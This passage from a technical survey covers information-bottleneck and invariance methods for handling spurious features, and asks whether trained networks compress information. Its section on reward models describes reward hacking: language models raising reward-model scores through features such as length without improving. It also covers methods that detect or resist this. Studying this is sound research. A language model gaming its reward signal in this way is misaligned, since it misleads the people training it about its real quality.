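The paper's abstract also wrongly gives a false-positive rate of 53% for a network trained on medical images and tested on handwritten digits. In the detailed results, this network, which was trained on colon images, has a rate of 38.2% on handwritten digits, and 53.0% is its average over all other domains.

The proposed remedy, a domain filter, uses two representations. A frozen DINOv2 network measures how far a new image is from its nearest neighbours in the training set. The filter flags the image if this distance exceeds a threshold set so that 99% of the training images pass. Images that pass go to an ordinary detector, which uses the fine-tuned network to check for unfamiliar classes. Adding the filter to the nearest-neighbour detector reduced the average rate for other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the rate within the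 domain almost unchanged.

The filter works less well when the training set contains outliers. A dataset of rocks included outliers such as a picture of a marble countertop, which made the threshold too loose. The filter lowered the rate for other domains only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Setting the threshold so that 98% of the training images passed lowered the rate to 27.9%. The averages exclude this dataset.

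## Independence conditions aimed at spurious features

A designer who has labels for the spurious feature S, or data from several environments E, can impose one of three conditions on the representation Z:

- Z ⊥ S: the representation has no information about the spurious feature.
- Z ⊥ S | Y: once the label is known, the representation adds nothing about the spurious feature.
- Y ⊥ E | Z: the representation has the same relation to the label in every environment, so one prediction head suits them all.

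The second condition is narrower than the independence test for minimality, Z ⊥ X | Y, because it restricts information about one feature rather than the whole input. None of the three conditions requires Z to be useful. A constant Z satisfies the first two, and also the third if label frequencies are the same in every environment. Designers therefore combine the conditions with an ordinary prediction loss.

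In the example of shape and colour, suppose colour matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another.

| Representation | Independent of colour | Independent of colour given the label | Same relation to the label in both environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | No | No | No |
| Shape and colour | No | No | No |
| Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

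Shape fails the first condition because shape and colour are both correlated with the label. In the first environment, 70% of the digits whose colour indicates 1 also have a shape that indicates 1. Any informative function of shape alone is therefore correlated with colour, and an encoder's output can be independent of colour only if the encoder uses colour to cancel the correlation. For example, it could output 1 for every digit whose shape indicates 1 when the colour indicates 0, but for only three in seven of them when the colour indicates 1. No prediction that is independent of colour can be more than 56.4% accurate in this environment, whereas predicting from shape alone is 75% accurate.

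The third condition depends on how common each label is. In an environment where 80% of the labels are 1, a digit whose shape indicates 1 has the label 1 with probability 0.923 instead of 0.75. Shape then fails the third condition, although it still matches the label 75% of the time and still satisfies the second condition.

### Why the causal direction matters

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right independence condition depends on how the data arose. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if changing the spurious feature S, with all else fixed, never changes its prediction. Nobody can check this directly, because ordinary data never contain the same input with two values of S. But such a predictor can use only the part of the input that S does not influence, and the causal structure determines how that part is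 related to S in the data.

- **The label causes the features.** A reviewer's opinion of a film, expressed as a star rating, shapes the text of the review, and S is the film's genre. If fans of one genre give higher ratings, the text that reflects the rating is correlated with genre. Once the rating is known, this correlation disappears, so the condition is Z ⊥ S | Y.
- **The features cause the label, and a third factor affects both S and the label.** Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and S is its sentiment. Books may attract both happier reviewers and more generous voters. The relevant text is then unrelated to sentiment, so the condition is Z ⊥ S. Conditioning on the votes would create a correlation, because a weak review with many votes is more likely to be about a book.
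- **The features cause the label, and the data collection selects on S and the label.** Suppose a dataset leaves out unhelpful positive reviews. This selection links the relevant text to sentiment through the votes, and conditioning on the votes breaks the link. The condition is again Z ⊥ S | Y, provided that sentiment does not itself affect how helpful the text is.

Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews. They penalised differences between the distributions of predictions for different values of S, either overall (the first condition) or separately for each label (the second). In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" to mark an arbitrary binary feature that was correlated with the review score. The score shapes the text here, so the second condition should in theory work better. With the second penalty, reversing the marks changed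 1.4% of the predicted labels. The first penalty reduced the share of changed labels to 2.8% at best, and lowered accuracy on the original data.

A second test used real sentiment as the spurious feature. The first penalty worked better when the label was readers' votes, and the second worked better when the label was the product category. In the category task, the first penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did. The encoder that cancels colour shows how this can happen. Its output is independent of colour across the dataset, but recolouring a single digit can change the output. For this reason, Veitch and colleagues describe the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance.

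Their guarantee for new data assumes that the causal relations and the label frequencies stay fixed while the association between S and the label changes. Under some further assumptions, the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training is also the best such predictor in the new setting. A non-invariant predictor may still do better, because invariance also excludes features that S influences but that help prediction in every setting.

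A designer who does not know the causal structure can try to learn it from several environments, as in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026). The paper considers three structures, each with its own independence condition: Z ⊥ E | Y, Y ⊥ E | Z and Z ⊥ E. The method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and gradually puts more weight on the condition that the representation can satisfy while still predicting the label. The environments must differ in enough ways for this to work. If only the reliability of colour varies, for example, shape satisfies all three conditions, so the data cannot show which structure is correct.

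Replacing S with E can also change the goal, even when both variables lead to the same independence condition. Veitch and colleagues point out that S might be the sentiment of a review and E the website it came from. The prediction would not need to stay the same if the review had appeared on another website.

### When invariance across environments is too weak

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM; Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) is a method for learning a representation on which a single head is optimal in every training environment. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues explain why IRM works on some problems and fails on others in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). They call stable features R fully informative if Y ⊥ X | R, which makes R a sufficient representation, and partly informative if other parts of the input add information about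 the label. For example, an animal's shape is fully informative when annotators can see it clearly, while the digit's shape in the colour example is only partly informative.

Suppose the label Y equals R, which is 0 for a cow's shape and 1 for a camel's. The background S equals R with a probability above one half that varies between environments E. The representation Z = (R, S) satisfies Y ⊥ E | Z, because R alone determines the label. Invariance therefore allows the representation to keep the background, and adding more environments of this kind does not change that.

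The head can then use the background without making any training errors. Consider a classifier that predicts "camel" when R + 0.5 S is at least 0.75. It is correct for all four combinations of 0 and 1. But if a new environment has a more extreme background, S = 2, a cow scores 1 and the classifier labels it a camel. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ordinary training and IRM both fail in this way when spurious features can take values outside their training range. If shape and background only occur in combinations seen in training, both methods succeed, even with classifiers that use the background.

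A bottleneck repairs this by removing the redundant background. If the background matches the animal 90% of the time, keeping both features takes 1.469 bits and keeping only the shape takes 1 bit. Ahuja and colleagues generalise this to linear classifiers under the following assumptions:

- The stable features are bounded, a gap separates the two classes, and new environments stay within the training range of these features.
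- The spurious features are a linear function of the stable ones plus bounded random noise with mean zero.
- Any label noise has the same rate in every environment and is independent of the features.

Among the classifiers with the lowest training error, their method chooses the one whose score (the number it compares with the threshold) has the lowest entropy. A score that uses spurious features includes their random noise, which raises its entropy, so the chosen classifier does not use them. The first assumption is essential because if the stable features can leave their training range, many dividing lines fit the training data equally well, and no algorithm is guaranteed to pick the right one.

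When features are only partly informative, the bottleneck alone can keep the wrong one, such as colour in the digit example. Ahuja and colleagues show that invariance can remove such a feature in linear regression if there are more than twice as many sufficiently different environments as input dimensions. They also describe a case that needs both, where the bottleneck removes a spurious feature that is a noisy copy of the stable feature, and invariance removes another that is a noisy copy of the label.

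The practical method adds two penalties to the training loss. The first approximates invariance by penalising the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to a scaling factor on the output. The second penalises the variance of the output, because the output's entropy is at most that of a normal distribution with the same variance. Variance is a rough substitute for information, since halving every output cuts the variance by three quarters without removing any information about the input.

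The table shows accuracy on new environments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | Invariance only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits, shape fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, shape partly informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO, photographs of objects | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

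The digit results match the theory well. In the second row, the bottleneck alone raises accuracy only to chance level for two classes, while invariance does much better. On the photographs, where Ahuja and colleagues assume that the stable features are fully informative, the bottleneck alone works best and adding invariance lowers accuracy.

The combination is also less reliable than the theorem suggests. On a synthetic version of the cow and camel task with three training environments, its error rate was 0%, compared with 42% for ordinary training. With six environments, its error rate was 43%, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone. Ahuja and colleagues suggest tuning the two penalties better, but this is difficult for a designer who does not know whether the stable features are fully informative.

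### What several environments can identify

Even a perfect test of Y ⊥ E | Z would not single out the stable features. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) asks which sets of input variables have the same relation to the label in every environment. He assumes that no environment changes how the label depends on its direct causes. Under two further conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. An invariant set stays invariant when any variable that is not an effect of the label is added, so there are usually many such sets, and the set of direct causes is the unique smallest one.

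Minimality picks out the label's direct causes, which invariance alone cannot do, but only if the environments meet Patel's two conditions. First, for every set of features that includes an effect of the label, the relationship between the set and the label must change across some environments. Second, the same must be true for every set that omits a direct cause. Suppose a digit's shape influences its label and the label influences its colour. Environments that differ only in colour meet the first condition but not the second. The share of 1-labels is the same in all of them, so the smallest invariant set is the empty set. If we add an environment in which 80% of the digits have a 1-shape, the share of 1-labels there is 65% instead of 50%. The empty set is then no longer invariant, and shape becomes the smallest invariant set.

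This approach is less suited to cases where the label causes the features, because the input may then contain no direct causes of the label. Finite samples are also an obstacle. In Patel's simulations, two natural tests with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejected invariant sets 49.3% and 100% of the time. The test he finally chose reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

Zhou and colleagues study how many environments are enough. In their model, the input has d dimensions, of which k are stable, and everything is normally distributed. The spurious part of the input in environment e is

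X_S = μ_e Y + noise,

where the vector μ_e sets how each spurious dimension responds to the label. A direction is recognisable as spurious if its response differs between environments. The differences between the vectors μ_e must therefore span all d − k spurious dimensions. Since m environments provide at most m − 1 independent differences, this criterion requires

m ≥ d − k + 1.

For an input with 20 dimensions, 4 of them stable, the criterion requires 17 environments. Meeting it guarantees identification except in special cases where effects cancel exactly, but fewer environments can suffice when the spurious variation has a simpler structure. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with 20 dimensions, four environments were enough to find all the stable features when each feature was a separate coordinate and the environments differed strongly.

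The strength of the differences also affects how much data the task needs. In the same model, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (mγ²),

where γ measures how much the environments differ. Halving γ quadruples the required data. On coloured digits, increasing the variation between environments raised the worst-group accuracy of IRM from 61% to 84%. It also raised that of ordinary training from 54% to 76%, so most of the improvement came from the data and not from the invariance penalty.

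Computation may be another limit. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search can find the stable direction from a moderate amount of data. If a related problem is as hard as they assume, no efficient algorithm can find it from that much data. In their simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. The proof concerns worst cases, and they list several kinds of structure that make the problem easier, such as stable features that occupy only a few coordinates.

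### Unique and redundant information

Halder and colleagues use partial information decomposition as another way to describe the difference between fully and partly informative features. It divides the information that R and S jointly have about the label into four parts: what is unique to R, what is unique to S, what both provide (redundancy) and what only the combination provides (synergy). None of the four can be negative, whereas the "shared" term in the three-way split of Liang and colleagues can be.

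The unique information in S is the minimum of I(Y;S|R) over all joint distributions of Y, S and R that preserve the joint distribution of each feature with the label. If R is fully informative, I(Y;S|R) is already zero, so S has no unique information. The decomposition for the two running examples, in bits, is as follows.

| Part of the information about the label | Animal, with a 95% background match | Digit, with shape and colour |
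| --- | --- | --- |
| Unique to the stable feature | 0.286 | 0 |
| Unique to the spurious feature | 0 | 0.342 |
| Redundant | 0.714 | 0.189 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0.070 |
| Total | 1 | 0.601 |

The digit's shape has no unique information about the label, because flipping the colour at random 18.75% of the time would produce a feature that matches the label exactly as often as shape does.

Halder and colleagues apply this to graphs, such as molecules, in which a stable subgraph determines the label and the rest is spurious. Some earlier methods train the estimated spurious part to be as informative about the label as possible. This also rewards unique information, which the true spurious part lacks when the stable part is fully informative. Halder and colleagues reward only the redundant information between the two parts.

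The decomposition shows what such an objective rewards, but not which feature is stable. In the table, the stable feature has all the unique information in one case and none in the other. Swapping the names R and S would also leave the redundancy unchanged. The method therefore needs other assumptions to tell the two parts apart.

### Reward models for language models

Developers use reward models to train language models on human preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that annotators prefer the first response is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. If the reward model relies on a spurious feature such as length, the language model can raise its score by writing longer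 answers that are no better. Researchers call this reward hacking. Reinforcement learning is a severe test of the reward model's representation because it pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model misjudges.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied the information bottleneck to this problem. Their reward model encodes each response as a noisy representation Z and computes the score from Z. In the notation used here, training should maximise

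I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y),

where Y is the annotators' preference. This is the conditional form that Fischer proposed. However, the loss they actually use compares every representation with the same normal distribution, whatever the label, so in practice InfoRM is an ordinary variational information bottleneck.

In simulations, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for the human annotators. As reinforcement learning continued, the score from a standard reward model kept rising while the gold score fell. With InfoRM, both scores rose, even when 25% of the training preferences were wrong. In another experiment, GPT-4 compared responses from seven-billion-parameter language models trained on real preferences. On requests for help, the model trained with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons against the one trained with a standard reward model and lost 12.0%. The standard method usually includes a penalty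 that keeps the language model close to its starting point, and against that version InfoRM won 49.0% and lost 19.5%.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of this work, uses the representation to detect reward hacking. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 judged to be hacked tended to lie far from the original model's responses in this representation. The method measures this distance, adjusted for how much the original responses vary in each direction, and penalises it during reinforcement learning. It also uses the share of responses that are statistical outliers as a warning sign. The penalty and the warning sign can work even if the bottleneck has not removed every spurious feature, provided that exploiting one moves the representation to an unusual place.

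The bottleneck by itself removes length only if length gives no information about the preference beyond what response quality gives. InfoRM therefore relies on the stable features carrying nearly all the information about the preference, which the designer cannot check from the preferences alone.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the representation into two noisy parts. Their method, CausalRM, works as follows:

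1. The reward head sees only the first part, and a bottleneck penalty limits how much information this part keeps.
2. A decoder reconstructs the language model's original representation from both parts, so that discarded information has somewhere to go.
3. An adversary tries to predict the preference from the second part, and the encoder learns to prevent it.

CausalRM is meant to make the reward independent of irrelevant attributes such as length. But its adversary removes information about preferences from the second part of the representation, and nothing directly removes length from the first. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the adversary removes it from the second part, and the decoder then favors keeping it in the first. Only the bottleneck counteracts this, so CausalRM also depends on length being redundant.

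Yang and colleagues compared four reward models. GoalRM, one of the baselines, learns representations by contrasting preferred and rejected responses. The first column of results shows how often each reward model preferred the better of two mathematical solutions. The next two columns show how often the language model, after reinforcement learning, gave the correct final answer on familiar and on new benchmarks.

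| Reward model | Choosing the better solution | Correct answers, familiar benchmarks | Correct answers, new benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

Reinforcement learning with InfoRM made the language model much worse at mathematics. The predicted reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, the failure InfoRM was meant to prevent. InfoRM's accuracy at choosing between solutions was only 1.8 percentage points below the standard reward model's, so that accuracy was a poor predictor of this failure. Miao and colleagues had tested InfoRM on dialogue and summaries, and a different penalty strength might suit mathematics better. On dialogue, InfoRM did not collapse, though an AI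 judge still preferred CausalRM's responses on familiar data, by 45.5% to 16.9% with the rest tied.

CausalRM's scores also varied little with the length of a solution, while the other reward models favoured shorter ones. In a further test, Yang and colleagues added an artificial spurious feature to the dialogue data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each. Average accuracy on the familiar datasets was lower than after training on unaltered data, by 11.4 percentage points for the standard reward model, 8.9 for GoalRM, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

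Minimal sufficiency does not explain this resistance. A rule that chooses the response with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right for 80% of the training pairs, while the standard reward model is right for only 70.6% of unaltered test pairs. The phrase therefore adds a lot of information about the preference, and a sufficient representation of the altered training data would have to keep it. Something else, such as the noise in their representations or the way they were tuned, must have limited the two methods' use of the phrase. Because the preference determined where the phrase went, the matching condition from Veitch and colleagues is Z ⊥ S | Y, which neither method imposes.

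## Whether trained networks discard irrelevant information

Bottleneck methods explicitly penalise excess information. Ordinary training only lowers the prediction loss, and irrelevant information need not affect that loss if the prediction head ignores it. Some researchers have still argued that ordinary training removes such information on its own. This claim has been hard to test, largely because I(X;Z) is hard to measure in a neural network.

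### The claim of a compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks on a task whose full distribution they knew. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely 12-bit patterns, and the label was binary with very little noise. The networks had up to seven layers, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Nearly all the neurons used the tanh activation function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) for each layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into.

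Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby followed 50 networks with different random starting weights. During the first few hundred epochs, I(Z;Y) rose as the networks fitted the labels. In a second phase lasting thousands of epochs, I(X;Z) fell, although nothing in the training loss rewarded this. The layers ended up close to the optimal information curve, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that deep networks learn approximately minimal sufficient representations. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase also removed information about the label.

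Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's explanation relied on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. At first, the average gradient is much larger than its variation between batches, so the weights drift steadily towards a lower error. After about 350 epochs, the variation dominates and the weights diffuse almost at random. They argued that this diffusion raises H(X|Z) as far as a low training error allows, which lowers I(X;Z) because H(X) is fixed.

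Saxe and colleagues challenged this account in 2018 by changing the activation function. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes the results. The tanh network compressed, but the same network did not when it used ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Its estimated I(X;Z) seemed to rise throughout training in every ReLU layer and fell only in the final layer, which used a sigmoid function. Saxe and colleagues attributed compression to functions that level off at both ends. As the weights grow, tanh outputs approach −1 or 1, and many inputs fall into the same outermost bins. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) summarises their further argument that diffusion could not be the general explanation, because ReLU networks usually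 showed no compression.

The choice of bins also affects whether compression appears. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so one method uses a single range from zero to the highest output during training. If a few outputs are very large, most of the others fall into the first bin. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead adapts the bins to the outputs at each stage. With this method, compression also appeared in networks without saturating activations, though it varied with the starting weights. Shwartz-Ziv restated the two-phase claim in his 2021 thesis.

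### Why the exact information often cannot change

The dispute over bins has a deeper cause. In many deterministic networks, the true value of I(X;Z) is the same whatever the network has learned. The argument has four steps:

1. The input determines Z exactly, so H(Z|X) = 0 and I(X;Z) = H(Z).
2. Suppose there are finitely many inputs, such as the 4,096 patterns. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, two inputs produce the same Z only if the weights satisfy certain equations exactly. Almost no choice of weights does.
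3. Each input therefore has its own value of Z, from which one could in principle recover X. This makes I(X;Z) equal to H(X), which is 12 bits here, before, during and after training.
4. If the inputs are continuous, Z is continuous too. Measuring Z more precisely then keeps revealing more about X, without limit, so I(X;Z) is infinite.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues used this argument in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to reinterpret the earlier experiments. They credit the underlying observation to earlier work, including Amjad and Geiger's *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018). Making a layer narrow does not avoid the problem, because even a single real number can encode an unlimited amount of information. Some layers do avoid it, such as those whose neurons can take only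 a few values.

A binned estimate can still change while the exact information stays constant. Suppose a neuron receives four equally likely inputs, two from each class, and we divide its range into four bins of width 0.5.

| Stage of training | Outputs for the four inputs | Exact I(X;Z) | Binned estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Late | −0.99, −0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

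The estimate fell because outputs for the same class moved into the same bin, even though all four outputs are still different. With much narrower bins, the estimate would have stayed at 2 bits. According to *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), the estimates resemble those of a minimal sufficient representation when the bins are wider than the gaps within a class but narrower than the gaps between classes. If the bins are wider than both, both information estimates drop close to zero. Goldfeld and colleagues reran Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network with different bin sizes and found that the estimate of I(X;Z) approached its constant true value as the bins shrank. They concluded that the earlier studies had measured how tightly the representations cluster.

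In low-precision networks, I(X;Z) can be computed exactly instead of estimated, because each neuron can take only a limited number of values. *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks* (2021) does this and reports compression in the last hidden layer of the tanh networks, but not in the hidden layers of the ReLU networks. Networks can therefore lose information about the input during training, but these results do not support the claim that all networks go through a compression phase.

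### Clustering with noise

Adding noise is another way to make I(X;Z) informative. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks with a little Gaussian noise on the output of every hidden neuron. Inputs that produce similar outputs are then hard to tell apart, and I(X;Z) is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely changed the number of errors (51 on average, compared with 50 without noise).

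In a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh network, I(X;Z) first rose as the representations spread out, then fell once the representations of same-class inputs began to cluster in the corners of the tanh range. Goldfeld and colleagues then added a penalty that kept most neurons from saturating. Tight clusters no longer formed and the compression disappeared, without loss of accuracy.

Compression can also occur without saturation. I(X;Z) fell in a network with linear activations. It also fell in a two-neuron example with leaky ReLU, a function that never levels off, which contradicts the explanation of Saxe and colleagues. A standard ReLU network showed almost no compression, because its positive outputs kept spreading out while the rest gathered at zero.

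In a larger, deterministic network for handwritten digits, binning could not detect clustering in whole layers because, even with two bins per neuron, nearly all of the 10,000 images had their own combination of bins. Measured by distance, however, the representations of images of the same digit had moved closer together in the last two layers. Training therefore does cluster representations, but this removes information only for someone who reads them with limited precision or through noise.

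### Neural collapse and mutual information

Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, tested whether tight clusters and low mutual information go together. They measured clustering with a statistic from research on neural collapse, an extreme form of clustering in the last hidden layer of well-trained classifiers. In neural collapse, the representations of each class shrink to a single point, and these points are all equally far apart. For two classes i and j with centres μ_i and μ_j and variances V_i and V_j, the statistic is based on the ratio

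(V_i + V_j) / ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²,

which they combine over all pairs of classes. A low score means that the clusters are tight and well separated.

They trained about 500 models with eight architectures on five datasets of images and text. Instead of following the networks during training, they compared finished networks from two groups:

- **Conditional entropy bottleneck.** These encoders add noise whose strength they learn for each input. Adilova and colleagues varied the weight γ on prediction from 2 to 1,000 and measured the remainder I(X;Z|Y) with the bound that Fischer's method provides.
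- **Gaussian dropout.** These networks multiply neurons' outputs by random factors that average 1. Adilova and colleagues varied a term that encourages or discourages clustering, and used a separate neural network to estimate I(X;Z). They proved that this kind of noise keeps I(X;Z) finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh, as three of them had already proved for ReLU.

In the bottleneck networks, the rank correlation between information and the collapse score was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data. In the dropout networks, it was −0.46 on training data. A low score means tight clusters, so networks with tighter clusters tended to keep more information about the input. Goldfeld and colleagues had found the opposite when they followed individual networks during training.

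Differences in noise can explain the reversal. A bottleneck network with a small γ adds a lot of noise, which removes information about the input but also scatters each class. With a larger γ, the classes form tight clusters, but the noise may be so weak that individual inputs within a cluster remain distinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues used noise of a fixed strength, so inputs became harder to distinguish as their representations moved closer together.

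The relationship also depends on the training settings. Among dropout networks, the correlation was −0.54 in the set that underfitted, 0.27 in the set that fitted normally and 0.37 in the set that overfitted. Adilova and colleagues suspect that a network's ability to generalise affects both quantities, but they did not test this. They also caution that their results depend on the estimators they used. The experiments show at least that tight clusters are not reliable evidence of a nearly minimal representation.

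### A generalised bottleneck theory

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, try to recover a compression phase by replacing I(X;Z) with another measure of complexity. For an input with N features, it is

(1/2N) Σ [I(X_i;Q) + I(X_−i;Q)],

where the sum runs over all features, X_i is one feature and X_−i is all the others. Q is based on the network's output, reweighted to emphasise correct predictions. The measure is low when the output depends on combinations of features, so that single features, or sets with one feature missing, provide little information about it.

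In small networks, this measure rose and then fell during training with each of five activation functions, including ReLU, while the usual binned estimate fell only with tanh. This measure also fell in image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers. When the language model BERT was trained to classify news headlines, the results varied widely unless it had first been trained on random labels.

These results do not show that the networks discarded information about the input. Suppose the input is two random bits and the network predicts the label perfectly, so Q is the output. If the output records whether the bits differ, neither bit alone provides any information about it, and the new measure is zero. If the output copies the first bit, the measure is 0.5. Yet both outputs have 1 bit of information about the input. A fall in the new measure can therefore mean that a network has started to combine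 features, even if I(X;Z) has not changed. Westphal and colleagues also rely mainly on binning, although they report similar results with another estimator.

### What probes recover from trained encoders

A probe is a new head trained to predict some variable T from a frozen encoder's output. It lets researchers test for one property at a time instead of measuring all of I(X;Z). If the probe's log loss on new data is below H(T), the difference is an estimated lower bound on I(Z;T), for the same reason as in the variational bottleneck.

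Sevetlidis probed encoders trained on his earlier example, in which the class indicator C determines the best classification and the confidence level K also affects the label probabilities. The encoders received continuous, noisy measurements of C and K. Some learned to predict the more probable class, and others learned the exact probability.

| Encoder | Accuracy for C | Accuracy for K | Accuracy for both together |
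| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow, trained on the class | 100% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Wide, trained on the class | 100% | 31.3% | 37.3% |
| Narrow, trained on the probability | 99.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| Wide, trained on the probability | 100% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Wide, random weights | 86.0% | 34.7% | 31.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The narrow encoder trained on the class came close to the minimal representation for classification, as far as the probes could detect. The wide one kept some information about K that was irrelevant to its task. But the probes recovered slightly more about K from the encoder with random weights, so the wide encoder may only have failed to remove information that was already easy to read from the input.

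Sevetlidis then used iNaturalist photographs of 277 species, which belong to 106 genera and 40 families. He started with a network pre-trained on ImageNet and trained versions of it to predict the family, genus or species. The encoders had either 512 output dimensions (wide) or 64 (narrow). The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on the frozen encoders.

| Encoder | Family | Genus | Species |
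| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trained only | 74.6% | 62.4% | 46.2% |
| Wide, trained on family | 78.9% | 61.8% | 42.9% |
| Narrow, trained on family | 82.3% | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Wide, trained on genus | 77.2% | 69.9% | 49.1% |
| Wide, trained on species | 78.1% | 67.7% | 54.2% |
| Narrow, trained on species | 76.9% | 66.6% | 51.5% |

Training the wide encoder on family alone lowered species accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points from the pre-trained network's 46.2%. The narrow encoder lost 14.7 points, while its family accuracy was higher. This suggests that limited width, more than the training task, caused the network to discard details about species. The probe could also account for part of the gap, since a linear classifier can use more features in 512 dimensions than in 64.

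Even the narrow encoder kept information beyond the family. All species were equally common in the test, so knowing only the family would let a probe identify at most one species per family, or 40 of 277 (14.4%). The probe's accuracy was 31.5%. The encoder could still be minimal for log loss, because the exact family probabilities can also contain clues about the species. For example, one species may resemble another family more than its relatives do.

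A successful probe shows that information is present in a form this kind of probe can use. To check that the probes were not finding spurious patterns, Sevetlidis trained some on shuffled species labels, and their accuracy was at most 0.4%. A failed probe is harder to interpret because the information may be absent, it may be in a form the probe cannot use, or the probe may have had too little data. Probes can therefore reveal excess information but cannot establish that none remains. They also do not show whether the network's own head uses the information they find.

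### Why accuracy cannot reveal minimality

We can't tell from a network's predictions whether its representation is minimal. In the running example, an encoder that outputs η(X) has 2 bits of information about the input. Suppose we append the 16 random bits in U to its output and give the head zero weight on them. The predictions, accuracy and log loss stay the same, but the representation now has 18 bits of information about the input.

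Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, generalizes this observation. The paper defines a fiber as the set of all encoder–head pairs that make the same predictions. Predictions determine a property of the representation exactly when every permitted pair in the fiber agrees on that property. They therefore don't determine minimality whenever the permitted models include both the original encoder and one with unused coordinates. The same is true of invariance to a nuisance and other properties that an unused coordinate can change.

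Restricting the permitted models can make minimality identifiable. For example, if the head outputs η(X) and never gives the same output for two different values of Z, then Z must be a function of η(X) and is therefore minimal. Ordinary classifiers do not meet this condition, since they often map hundreds of dimensions to a few class probabilities.

Sevetlidis demonstrated the problem on trained networks by appending information that their heads did not use. On Office-Home, a dataset of objects in different visual styles, adding a style label raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the style from 66.7% to 100%. The network's predictions all stayed the same because its head did not use the label.

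He also compared networks trained on Waterbirds in different ways, choosing versions with similar validation accuracy and loss. In the table, the background probe's accuracy is averaged over land and water, so guessing gives 50%. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the representation varies substantially.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Background probe | Effective rank |
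| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Deterministic bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Variational information bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| Penalty on changes under augmentation | 89.0% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.8% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

The methods reached nearly the same accuracy with very different representations. The two bottlenecks reduced the effective rank by about 95% but lowered the background probe's accuracy by only 6.6 and 3.2 percentage points. A representation that varies in only about two directions can therefore still contain a lot of information about the background.

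### Testing minimality as well as sufficiency

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they test whether groups of neurons represent probabilities, such as a posterior over an object's position. They often try to decode the posterior from neural activity. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) point out in *When sufficiency is insufficient* that this tests only sufficiency. A group of neurons that merely copied the sensory input would also pass, since the raw input is always sufficient.

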